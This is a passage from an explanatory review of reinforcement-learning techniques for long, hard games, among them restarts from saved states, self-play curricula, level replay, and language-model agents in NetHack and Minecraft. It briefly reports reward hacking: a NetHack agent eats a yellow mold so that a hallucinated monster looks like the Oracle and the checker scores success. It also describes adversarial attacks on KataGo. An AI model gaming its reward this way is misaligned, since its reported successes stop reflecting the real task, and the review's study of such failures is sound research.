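Shorter continuations gave less reliable results. After 5 million more decisions, the Regent won 148 test games, up from 118, but the gain disappeared in a further 2,048 games, where the new agent won 252 and the old one 251. When win rates are this low, an apparent improvement can easily be due to chance, even over a thousand games.

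All these continuations used failure-driven restarts, and Chen and Xie report no matching runs without them. We therefore can't tell how much of the gains came from the restarts and how much from more practice at the hardest level.

The released agents' win rate, averaged over five characters, is 80.2 percent at Ascension 0, 51.8 percent at Ascension 8, 22.8 percent at Ascension 9 and 8.05 percent at Ascension 10. The Ironclad has the highest win rate at Ascension 10, the highest level, and the Necrobinder has the lowest, at 1.6 percent.

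The fall may be steep partly because the agents, which trained mostly at lower levels, hardly adapt their play to the difficulty. Chen and Xie took positions from the earlier Ironclad agent's games at Ascension 10 and changed the difficulty input to 0. The agent's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 16 to 80 percent, but it chose a different action in only 5.9 percent of decisions.

### Tree search and a language model on the same games

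Spire Mentor, an open-source agent, simulates thousands of continuations before each move in a fight. Its reported average win rate at Ascension 10 is 14.0 percent, but the version of the game it played had a bug that made this level easier. When Chen and Xie ran it in their own system on 400 games per character, it won 8.8 percent. Their agents won 8.2 percent of the same games without searching ahead.

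Results differed widely between characters. Spire Mentor won three times as often with the Silent (6.8 against 2.3 percent), but only a third as often with the Regent (4.5 against 13.8 percent). Chen and Xie also combined the two programs, with their earlier Regent agent choosing the cards and route and Spire Mentor's search playing the fights. The combination won 70 of 400 games, compared with 55 for the Regent agent alone and 18 for Spire Mentor alone. Spire Mentor's main weakness with the Regent was evidently its choice of cards and route.

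OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won none of its 11 games at Ascension 10. It read a text description of each position and had no tools or game guide. It reached the final bosses in five games, and on average it got slightly further than Chen and Xie's agents in the same games. Those agents won only one of the 11, so the test doesn't show which is better. The results suggest that the model's true win rate with this interface is below about 24 percent. Chen and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the best language models won up to 35 percent of games at the same difficulty. That test used screenshots and gave models access to a game wiki, so win rates may depend heavily on how a model receives the game.

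### A much stronger agent with similar restarts

AlphaDefect, which its developers described on 1 December 2026, wins 62 to 77 percent of games at Ascension 10 without search, depending on the character, and 68 to 80 percent with search in the hardest fights. It plays later versions of the game than Chen and Xie's agents, but those versions are still hard for people. Players who upload their runs to a community site win 11 to 20 percent at this difficulty.

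Like Chen and Xie's agents, AlphaDefect trains with PPO on the game's own code and practises from states it has reached itself. For most characters, it plays complete runs in half the copies of the game. In the other half, it practises single fights or the two final bosses in sequence.

The program mostly chooses starting positions for the two final bosses using weights proportional to [p(1 − p)]³, where p is the agent's estimated chance of winning. A position with even odds is therefore about 21 times as likely to be chosen as one with a 10 percent chance, compared with 2.4 times under Chen and Xie's rule. The program also skips the 15 percent of positions that look worst, so the agent spends less time on hopeless decks.

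Chen and colleagues tested the practice fights by switching them off late in the Ironclad's training. They trained an agent that had already learned from 600 million decisions for another 140 million, with and without practice fights. It won 57.3 percent of 1,000 test games with them and 58.1 percent without them. The 95 percent interval for the effect of removing them runs from a loss of 3.0 percentage points to a gain of 4.6, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

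The comparison used one training run per version, with one character. By the end, the agent was reaching the last act in 85 percent of its games, so it was getting plenty of late-game practice from complete games. Practice fights could still matter much earlier in training, when an agent seldom gets that far, but nobody has tested this.

Changing the information the agent receives had much larger effects in the same experiment. Without inputs that identify individual cards, relics (items with permanent effects) and enemies, the agent won no games. Without calculated values such as the damage each card would do, its win rate fell by 8.3 points. These results also come from changing an agent late in training, and they don't explain the whole gap between AlphaDefect and Chen and Xie's agents. But they give no reason to attribute the gap to restarts, which both systems use.

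Even for this much stronger agent, the two final bosses account for 47 to 68 percent of losses, depending on the character. Chen and colleagues took 241 Defect runs that had failed there and replayed both fights with new shuffles. The agent won 41 percent of the replays. A solver with advance information about what would happen won 79 percent, so most of these decks were capable of winning. Some of the solver's advantage came from information no player has, so the test can't show how many losses better play could prevent.

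An agent that restarts only from its own states will mostly practise with the kinds of deck it already builds. AlphaDefect's Silent agent, for example, almost stopped using cards based on small knives called shivs. Chen and colleagues trained another version that took half of its data from positions in human games. They reconstructed these positions by starting from each game's final deck and undoing the recorded changes floor by floor, and the agent played on from there with its own policy.

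Once the agent was strong, training continued without the human positions. The resulting agent won 72.7 percent of its games, about the same as the original agent's 71.3 percent. However, it used both shivs and poison, and it picked two important shiv cards about 30 percent of the time.

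## Go, chess and other two-player games: self-play and training from mid-game positions

In a two-player game, the opponent makes half of the moves, so an agent must be able to play positions it wouldn't have chosen. It also needs an opponent to practise against, and designers usually have it play against itself. Self-play makes discovery much easier but can leave large gaps in the positions the agent encounters.

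### A winner in almost every game

In self-play, one network chooses the moves for both sides and learns from both. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go this way. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Two copies of the same agent are equally strong, so a correct value function predicts about 0 at the start of the game. If one side then wins, its result is better than predicted and the loser's is worse. On the twenty-step chain, an untrained agent needs about a million episodes to get a result that differs from the prediction, but in self-play the first game that either side wins provides one. A beginner's win is mostly luck, and training also reinforces the winner's bad moves, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side.

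In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same pace as the agent, which keeps the odds of winning near one half. Florensa and colleagues, by contrast, had to search for starting states from which their robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes self-play as a curriculum that runs from easy to hard. It credits this curriculum with cutting training from weeks or months for AlphaGo, which also learned from human games, to days for AlphaGo Zero, which used only self-play. But as West, Maire and colleagues (2019) note in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, AlphaGo was also highly customised to Go, and AlphaGo Zero changed how the search evaluates positions. We therefore can't tell from the difference in training time how much the curriculum contributed.

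Self-play gives a much weaker signal when most games are draws. West and colleagues scored a draw as −0.5 for both sides to discourage draws.

### Generals.io: when neither side can find the win

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two beginners may play for a very long time without either winning. Each player starts with one cell, the general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and gathers an army while taking over more of the map. A player wins by capturing the enemy general. The generals start at least 17 steps apart, and players see only their own cells and the cells next to them. Because the generals are so hard to find, self-play alone doesn't solve the problem of discovering wins.

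Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate human players, then used self-play with extra rewards for having more land, troops and castles than the opponent. Self-play made the agent stronger, but without the extra rewards it became too aggressive and easy to exploit. The agent with extra rewards beat the one without them in 71.9 percent of games.

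In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped both the human games and the extra rewards. They started training with the generals only 2–6 steps apart, then widened the range in stages to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28. Training moves to the next stage once the agent wins at least 60 percent of 512 test games against an opponent that moves at random. The test needs a fixed opponent because an agent playing itself wins about half of its games however much it has improved.

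This is similar to a reverse curriculum, but it needs no saved states because the program that generates the maps can place the generals closer together. The threshold of winning 60 percent of games against random moves is also easy to meet. An agent that reaches it can find and capture a general fairly often, and self-play can improve it from there.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games on the public server, where the generals start at the normal distance. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best of all time.

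Straka and colleagues say that starting training at the full distance is ineffective, but their main experiments test other parts of the method, so it is unclear how much the curriculum contributed. Straka's account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, doesn't mention the curriculum. He instead credits a new simulator that runs about 50 million moves per second, up from about 3,500. With that many games, even very rare wins might have been enough to start the learning. A run at full distance on the fast simulator would show whether they were.

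Extra rewards still made early learning faster. One test compared four runs with extra rewards and four without. After 24 hours, the agents that received them were 150 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games against the others. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63 percent.

### Positions that both copies avoid

Once games end in wins and losses, the main difficulty is covering enough different positions. AlphaZero chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which mainly explores moves that its neural network rates highly and evaluates the resulting positions with the network's value function. After the game, the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result. AlphaZero picks moves partly at random early in a game and later plays the move that the search examined most.

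Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, argue that this leaves too little variety later in the game. If the network wrongly rates a move as bad, both copies tend to avoid it, so the network gets little evidence to correct the mistake. An agent in a single-player game can often do without knowing how to play the positions it avoids, but in a two-player game the opponent may choose the move that leads to them.

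A long game also provides only one result to learn from, and many of its moves may have little effect on that result. Games of Generals.io lasted about 730 turns on average in self-play, and many were effectively over long before the end. Late positions are therefore worth extra practice only while either side can still win. To avoid training on moves that mattered little, Straka and colleagues used only the quarter of moves whose advantages were largest in absolute value. In a 24-hour test, agents trained on a selection of moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points above agents trained on all of them. Both groups learned about equally fast per move played, but the agents trained on fewer moves completed more rounds of training because each round took less time.

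### Learning the endgame first

West and colleagues instead trained their agent on late positions first and added earlier ones on a fixed schedule. At the start of training, the search can't reach the end of a game from the opening, so its preferred moves reflect only the untrained network's estimates. Near the end of a game, the search does reach wins and losses, which can correct those estimates.

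In Reversi, the agent kept the last quarter of each game for the first pass through the training data, then the last half until pass 100, the last three quarters until pass 500, and whole games after that. To avoid searching for moves it would discard, the agent played the early moves at random. If games averaged 60 moves and it was keeping the last half, it played the first 30 moves at random and searched only from there. If the game ended during the random moves, the agent went back to an earlier position and searched from that point.

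In effect, the agent started from random mid-game positions. Unlike the backward training in Pommerman, this requires no recordings. But random moves produce positions that good players would rarely reach, and the agent spends its early training on those.

West and colleagues compared this agent with one that trained on whole games throughout. They tested both in complete games against fixed opponents, in Reversi and in a simplified Racing Kings, a chess variant in which players race their kings across the board. They ran each experiment three times. In both games, the endgame-first agent won more often early in training for the same computing time. It also won more often after the same number of network updates, so the time saved by the random moves doesn't explain the whole gain.

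After the same number of self-play games, however, the two agents performed about equally well in Reversi, and the endgame-first agent's lead in Racing Kings soon disappeared. The other agent had apparently learned very little from the early positions, which fits West and colleagues' explanation. The main benefit was that the endgame-first agent learned as much from each game with less computation.

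The advantage didn't last in either game. In Reversi, the agents drew level after about 6,000 minutes, when both seemed to have reached the limit of what their network could learn. In Racing Kings, they drew level after about 4,000 minutes, while there was still room to improve. The endgame-first agent's average win rate in Racing Kings had dropped for a while around the time of the last changes to the schedule. West and colleagues chose the schedule more or less arbitrarily and suggest that a better one would be based on how far from the end of the game the agent can judge positions accurately.

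### Starting from an archive of earlier positions

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit starts some self-play games from the opening and the rest from positions in an archive. The idea comes partly from Go-Explore's archive, but Go-Explore favours high-scoring routes, while Go-Exploit picks positions at random for more variety. The agent then plays itself from the chosen position as in AlphaZero, with some randomness in the first few moves from there. This adds random choices to the middle and end of the game, which AlphaZero explores much less.

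Trudeau and Bowling tried four archives. One held all positions from actual play, and another held only the most recent of these. The other two held positions that the search had examined during games started from the opening position, including some that were never played. Even unplayed positions matter, because the network's evaluations of them affect which move the search selects.

Trudeau and Bowling tested Go-Exploit in Connect Four and in Go on a small 9-by-9 board, with 30 training runs for each version. AlphaZero and Go-Exploit trained on the same number of positions, and they tuned the settings for each separately. Training lasted 600 steps in Connect Four and 900 in Go. The table gives Go-Exploit's score in complete games against AlphaZero, counting a draw as half a win.

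| Archive | Connect Four, step 300 | Connect Four, step 600 | Go, step 300 | Go, step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All played positions | 53.8% | 64.3% | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Recent played positions | 48.3% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Sample of searched positions | 51.3% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Recent searched positions | 58.2% | 63.2% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

Go-Exploit beat AlphaZero by the end of training with all four archives, and the choice of archive mattered much less than having one. In Go, its lead was largest early on, and AlphaZero eventually did about as well against a separate test opponent. In Connect Four, AlphaZero with different settings could also match Go-Exploit's final results against the test opponent, but it took longer. Go-Exploit's main advantage was therefore faster learning, and these experiments don't show that it would end up stronger after very long training.

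Go-Exploit also predicted results more accurately than AlphaZero. In games from the opening, its average squared error was 0.151 to 0.170 in Connect Four, compared with 0.196 for AlphaZero, and 0.214 to 0.241 in Go, compared with 0.293. AlphaZero had trained only on games from the opening, which might have given it an advantage on this test. But each program predicted the results of its own games, so some of the difference may come from Go-Exploit's games being easier to predict.

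Go-Exploit's improvement may come more from the number of games it finished than from late practice. Games that start partway through are shorter, so it finished about twice as many for the same number of positions, which gave it more independent results to learn from. In Connect Four, it finished more than 323 games per training step, compared with AlphaZero's 147. One could separate the two effects by giving AlphaZero more results without changing where its games start, for example by searching less on most moves so that it can play more games.

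### KataGo's unusual openings

KataGo, an open-source Go program, already used that technique. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo searches thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and much less on the rest, which lets it finish more games. When Trudeau and Bowling added this search method to Go-Exploit in Connect Four, Go-Exploit learned even faster, which suggests that it had still had too few game results to learn from.

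KataGo also varies its starting positions. On a full-size board, it plays an average of about 14 opening moves directly from the network's probabilities, without searching. In 5 percent of games, it also makes an unusual early move: it picks three to ten moves at random and plays the best of them. It then adjusts the points that White gets for moving second to make the new position fair. In 2.5 percent of positions, it briefly tries an alternative move to learn how to answer it.

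Wu thought these measures probably had little effect on KataGo's strength beyond providing a minimum of variety. He used them mainly to prepare KataGo for analysing amateur games, which contain mistakes that strong players wouldn't make. Trudeau and Bowling's results in Connect Four are broadly consistent with his view. KataGo's ways of varying positions made AlphaZero learn slightly faster, but Go-Exploit helped much more. They didn't make this comparison in Go, the game KataGo was designed for.

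Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a later experiment in which KataGo trained for a week on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many consider the problem the hardest ever composed in Go, and earlier programs had almost entirely failed at it. About 70 percent of the self-play games started from the problem or from positions in its known variations. The rest were ordinary games, to keep KataGo good at normal play.

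The program gave later positions in the variations less weight, so that it was about equally likely to choose each move number. If every move has two possible replies, about half of all the positions lie at the very end, where there is almost nothing left to play, so choosing among all positions with equal probability would have picked these too often.

After the training, KataGo found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, and it suggested new ones. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2. Training from these positions evidently corrected most of the weakness left by ordinary self-play, although KataGo still misjudged some variations. This was a single informal run, with no comparison to a version trained only from the problem's first position.

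In 2020, KataGo's developers began taking 5 to 10 percent of the training positions from human games and other outside sources, using some as starting positions and others as hints about moves to search. According to KataGo's *Releases*, the resulting networks were "not necessarily stronger" and may have been slightly weaker in games against earlier versions. The notes suggest this was because the networks also had to learn shapes that seldom arise in self-play. Later versions were much stronger, but the developers had also lowered the learning rate, so the improvement can't be credited to the new positions.

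In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), Wu, writing as lightvector, asked players to send him examples of good moves that KataGo overlooked. About once a month, he added new starting positions for KataGo's self-play games. He didn't label the right moves, so KataGo had to learn them by playing on from those positions. Games between versions of KataGo are a poor test of this kind of training because both sides tend to avoid the positions it targets.

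### An opponent that looks for the gaps

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave KataGo a harder test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program specifically to beat it. In the best-known attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, has learned to beat KataGo in the same way.

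In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of it (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*).

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the updated networks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that one of them beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 65 percent of games when KataGo's search used 4,096 steps per move, and in 27 percent when it used 65,536. KataGo's developers added more positions, but another adversary beat a network from May 2024 in 56 percent of games even at 65,536 steps, by getting it to build larger rings. A different attack, which doesn't involve rings, beat the December network in 91 percent of games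 at 512 steps but worked less well against deeper searches.

The extra starting positions therefore didn't make KataGo safe from variations on the attack or from different attacks. To measure how much they helped, researchers would have to train a matching network without them, then train adversaries against both networks. A larger share of such games might work better. KataGo's developers used a 70 percent share for a single Go problem, but less than 1 percent for a whole family of attacks.

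## NetHack and Minecraft: long games whose world is new each time

NetHack and Minecraft generate a new world for each game, unlike Go, where every game starts on the same empty board and a lesson from one position can be useful in any later game. An agent that restarts from a state saved late in one game practices on that game's map as well as the late position. It may learn how to fight the monsters there, a skill that helps in any dungeon, or only that the stairs on this map are behind the second door. Either lesson raises its success rate from the saved state, so the agent has to be tested in new worlds to find out whether what it learned carries over.

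Resnick and colleagues' agents mastered their training mazes but couldn't solve new ones. To reduce this risk, a designer can save states from many different worlds, so that memorising any one map helps the agent little. The program can also keep only part of a state, as AlphaDefect does for its practice fights. In NetHack and Minecraft, though, designers have mostly changed the reward rather than the starting state.

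### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its walls, monsters and items as text characters. To win, the player must descend through about fifty levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent, so a player who dies starts again at the top of a new dungeon. People often need years to win for the first time, even with the game's wiki, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

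Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) note in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that successful human games of NetHack take between 10,000 and 100,000 turns on average. If the risk of death were the same every turn, it could be no higher than about 1 in 53,000 for a player to have an even chance of surviving 37,000 turns. The player must also find good equipment and gain experience, because a weak character soon dies on the lower levels.

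Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that hand-written bots took the top three places in a 2021 competition to measure how far programs could get in the game. The best bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network, and its best single game scored about five times as much. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap in median scores at more than four times. They may have been comparing the bots with purely neural agents, since RAPH, the winner of the neural prize, also relied heavily on hand-written rules.

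No bot came close to winning NetHack. The best, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, just above what players consider a beginner's score. Its results depended heavily on its character, which changed from game to game. When it played a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, it scored over 30,000 in about one game in twenty and reached the tenth level about as often.

RAPH changed what its network practised without using resets. Hand-written code explored the dungeon, ate and managed items, while the network learned only to fight. Its designers therefore took the stretches of play in which a hostile monster was in view and joined them into training episodes. The network trained only on these fights, with a new dungeon each game. The fights were limited to those the rest of the program survived long enough to reach, so the method couldn't provide practice against monsters near the bottom of the dungeon.

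### Paying the agent to see more of the dungeon

An agent trained on NetHack's own score can do well by staying on the safer upper levels, where monsters keep appearing and it earns points for killing them. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* proposes a "scout" reward instead, which the agent gets for each map square it sees for the first time. Each level has a finite number of squares, so the agent eventually has to go deeper to earn more.

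The scout reward is a form of intrinsic reward, but its count resets in every game. The agent therefore still gets reward on the upper levels after it has seen thousands of them. The reward along a route to the lower levels never runs out, whereas it could in the two-maze example used to motivate Go-Explore.

Matthews and colleagues used the scout reward to train the strongest learned agent they knew of. One part of the agent, the controller, chooses how much weight to give five rewards: seeing new squares, going up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience. A second part then plays for between 1 and 128 steps to maximise the weighted total. Each weight can take three values, so the controller has 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. It can favour food when the character is hungry and exploration at other times, whereas adding the rewards together would require fixing the weights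 in advance.

A reward for going up can help even though the player needs to go down, because the dungeon has side branches and an agent that always descends can't return to one it has missed. The entrance to the first branch, the Gnomish Mines, is on one of levels 2 to 4. A plain PPO agent entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games. Matthews and colleagues' agent often reached both the Mines and the Oracle, who lives on one of levels 5 to 9 of the main dungeon. It also found the entrance to the Sokoban branch, one level below the Oracle, about twice as often as the next best method.

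These results come from training with five random seeds for 40 billion steps each, and they still cover only about the top fifth of the dungeon. Matthews and colleagues describe no restarts or staged tasks. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* uses small custom tasks, such as picking up the right one of two gems, but only to test changes to the interface.

The discount factor, which reduces a reward's value for every step the agent has to wait for it, helps explain why the agent needs nearby rewards. When Matthews and colleagues raised the factor, PPO's performance improved up to 0.9995 and collapsed at higher values, probably because estimates of distant rewards became too noisy. At 0.9995, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for only 0.7 percent of its full value, so a win at the end of the game has almost no effect on how the agent plays at the beginning, even if the agent sometimes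 wins.

### Language models that keep notes

Language models have already learned a lot about NetHack from their training data, so they don't have to discover by chance that the player must go down. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested what they can learn from their own games by letting six models write notes and programs between games while the models themselves stayed unchanged. Each model played ten games as a Valkyrie, studied what had happened, revised its files and then played ten games in new dungeons. It repeated this forty times. It carried over only these files, and because the dungeons were new, a map of an earlier one would have been useless.

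Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 2,000 points in its first three rounds and about 5,800 in its last five. Most of the improvement came early, and its averages then ranged from 3,500 to 16,700. The other five models improved little or got worse. Each model had only one run, and its dungeons changed from round to round, so some of the variation comes from easier or harder games.

One of Claude's early games shows why depth can mislead. The character dug straight down to level 11 while still at the lowest experience level. With 3 of its 18 hit points left, it prayed for help at a bad moment and died with a score of 576. Claude then added a rule to its notes that it should pray only through a program it had written, which refuses when prayer would be dangerous. In a game nine rounds later, the character waited until the program allowed the prayer, recovered fully and went on to score 25,822. The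 rule works in any dungeon. (Later games still sometimes bypassed it, with fatal results.)

Restarting from the character on level 11 would have let an agent practice at a rare depth, but with a character that had little chance of surviving there. Slay the Spire 2 has the same problem when a restart uses a deck that can't beat the final bosses. A designer who builds late NetHack positions therefore has to choose suitable equipment and experience for the character, as well as the dungeon level.

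Claude's average score is only slightly above AutoAscend's median from 2021, even though Claude always played the Valkyrie and AutoAscend had to play every kind of character. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very high scores can raise an average much more than a median. Claude's games also stopped after two hours or 50,000 actions, which may have lowered its best scores.

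GPT-6 Astra has since won the whole game. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that it ascended on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns with a dwarven Valkyrie on the public server Hardfought. Its first attempt had come close. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs for reading the screen and carrying out routine actions, kept its memory in files and could consult the game's source code. It played each game from the ordinary start. Hand-written bots had won before, but on older versions of the game. *LuckyMera* (2023) explains that one of them, BotHack, relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works.

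GPT-6 Astra's win shows that an AI agent can finish NetHack without late-game restarts, though one win in three attempts doesn't give a reliable win rate, and the Valkyrie is among the easier characters. The model apparently didn't need restarts because it could read about the late game instead of practising it, which an agent learning from scratch can't do.

Search produces wins much more often. Antithesis, a software testing company, runs programs so that they repeat exactly. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, report that its system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of NetHack seeds, with a median time of under two minutes among the seeds it solves. The system is closer to Go-Explore's search phase than to an agent that can play an unseen dungeon, because it searches one fixed game at a time. But its winning paths pass through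 the late-game states that learned agents rarely reach. If someone saved states along winning paths through thousands of different dungeons, an agent could practise the whole game without overfitting to any one map.

### The chain to a diamond

Minecraft also generates a new world for each game, but its difficulty lies more in a long chain of items. The player begins with nothing in a landscape of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to do the following:

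1. Chop a log from a tree, turn it into planks, and make sticks and a crafting table from those.
2. Use the table to make a wooden pickaxe, and mine cobblestone with it.
3. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace from the cobblestone.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe and smelt it into ingots in the furnace.
5. Make an iron pickaxe, dig deep underground and find a diamond.

Mining a diamond in Minecraft requires an iron pickaxe or better, because a weaker one breaks the ore without yielding a diamond. Trees, caves and ore are in different places in each new world, so the agent can't memorise a route.

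Suppose an untrained agent has a one-in-ten chance per game of getting each of the twelve items in this chain once it has the one before. If only the diamond earns a reward, the agent needs about 10¹² games to get its first diamond. If each item instead earns a reward the first time the agent gets it in a game, the agent finds its first log within about ten games. If it learns to collect a log every time, it needs about ten more games to make its first planks, and at that rate the whole chain takes about 120 games.

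Milestone rewards therefore turn a product of waiting times into a sum, as a reverse curriculum does on the twenty-step chain, except that the agent learns the first step first instead of the last. They are also easier to use in generated worlds, because a milestone such as the first iron ingot of the game means the same thing in every world, while a saved state belongs to only one. The designer doesn't need resets, recordings or a way to run the game backwards.

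However, milestone rewards don't give the agent more time in the late game. If it passes each of the first eleven steps 90 percent of the time, it begins the search for a diamond in 31 percent of its games. If it passes each step 80 percent of the time, the share falls to 9 percent. The agent must also repeat all the early steps in every game, while restarting from a later state would let it skip them. Milestones can therefore replace altered starts for a discovery problem, but only partly for a coverage problem.

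The reward must also be hard to exploit. If every log earned a reward, the agent could chop trees forever, much as NetHack agents can kill monsters forever, so designers usually reward each item only once or up to a limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another failure in NetHack, where an agent trained to reach the Oracle recorded an unprecedented 40 percent success rate. It had learned to eat a yellow mold, which makes the character hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance to that of other monsters. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program counted the task as complete.

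### Human video, imagined practice and recorded data

Minecraft agents have reached diamonds with and without human examples. *Video PreTraining* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) started with about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't record which keys the players had pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours with their actions recorded. They trained one network on these recordings to guess the actions in the online videos, then trained a second to imitate the players.

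The second network, VPT, was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games, while skilled people usually need over 20 minutes. An agent with the same rewards but no video training earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Rewards for milestones only help if the agent can reach the first one by chance, and the human examples made that feasible.

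In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called DreamerV3 without examples of human play. It received one point for each of twelve items, from the log to the diamond, the first time it got them in a game. Games lasted up to 36,000 steps, or half an hour. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 2,800 full-length games. Other learning algorithms with the same rewards got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond, so the rewards alone weren't enough.

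DreamerV3 and VPT had different controls, so DreamerV3's success doesn't mean that VPT's human video was unnecessary. VPT used a mouse and keyboard and had to drag items around the crafting menu. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions, including one for making each item, and its version of the game let it break blocks much faster. An untrained agent is far more likely to make a wooden pickaxe with one command than with a long series of mouse movements.

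DreamerV3 used no curriculum and started every game in the ordinary way, but it does something similar to a restart inside its learned model of the game. The model predicts what will happen after each action, and DreamerV3 improves its policy on short imagined sequences that begin from moments in its earlier games. Once it has held an iron pickaxe, it can practise from that moment many times without crafting another. Because it draws these moments from everything it has played, rare ones remain rare in its practice unless the sampling gives them extra weight.

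Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recordings and never played the real game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports training it on about 2,500 hours of play from the data collected for VPT. Dreamer 4 used mouse and keyboard controls, and in tests it made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of games and found a diamond in 0.7 percent.

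Dreamer 4's imagined practice began from moments in human games, many of them later than an untrained agent would reach. In this it resembles the agents that start from points on a recording, but it uses a learned model instead of the simulator. Even so, only about one in forty of the games in which it obtained an iron pickaxe led to a diamond. The recordings contained fewer late moments than early ones, and finding a diamond may also take a long search even when the player knows what to do.

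Language models have now completed Minecraft's longest standard chain of tasks. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents wrote programs to control their characters and shared what they learned. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and entered the dragon's dimension after 13 and a half hours, but they needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. They killed it after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

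The team's players died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. In NetHack, a player's first death would have ended their game, but in Minecraft a dead player returns to life in the same world, where portals and buildings remain and teammates can recover dropped items. This preserved most of the team's progress and reduced the need for outside resets. This was one run on the Easy setting, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed.

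### Choosing whole worlds

Designers can also start each game from the beginning, as usual, and choose which worlds the agent plays. Researchers call a generated world a "level", which here doesn't mean a dungeon level. As with saved states, the agent learns little from levels it always wins or always loses.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) stores levels the agent has played and returns more often to those where its predictions were poor. A level's score is the average size of the advantages in its latest game, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. The program ranks the stored levels by score and gives each a weight of 1/rank. (It can also raise the weights to a power to favour the top levels more strongly.) Because a score goes out of date as the agent changes, the program also gives some probability to levels it hasn't used recently. The probability of replaying level i is

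(1 − ρ) × (i's share of the rank weights) + ρ × (i's share of the total waiting time),

where ρ sets the importance of waiting time. In this example, ρ is 0.3 and there are four stored levels.

| Level | Score | Rank weight | Draws since last use | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| B | 0.30 | 1/2 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 0.10 | 1/3 | 5 | 19% |
| D | 0.02 | 1/4 | 12 | 26% |

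Level D has the lowest score but is more likely to be drawn than B or C, because the program hasn't checked it for twelve draws. If the agent has forgotten how to play level D, the level's score will rise after the agent next plays it.

A related aim is to choose levels with high regret, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) defines as the difference between the best possible result and the agent's own. An impossible level has zero regret, so this rule should avoid it. But nobody knows the best possible result in a complex game, so programs have to estimate regret from the same kind of prediction errors.

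*No Regrets* (2024) found that these estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than regret, so the agent spent much of its time on levels it had already mastered. One possible reason is that an agent that always fails an impossible level soon learns to predict zero reward correctly, which gives the level a low score. On a level it always wins, its predictions of a large reward can still be somewhat wrong, so that level can score higher.

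The proposed replacement is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It favours levels whose outcome is uncertain, as do Florensa and colleagues' thresholds and Chen and Xie's weights for saved states. Selecting levels by learnability beat the earlier methods in mazes and simulated robot navigation, where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. *TRACED* (2025) keeps the regret estimate and adds measures of how badly the agent's model predicts the game and how much practice on one level helps with others.

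Learnability is harder to use in NetHack. An agent that never wins has p = 0 in every dungeon, so all dungeons score the same. The designer would have to define success as reaching a milestone, such as the Oracle. Measuring p also takes several games per dungeon, each of which can last thousands of turns.

### Craftax

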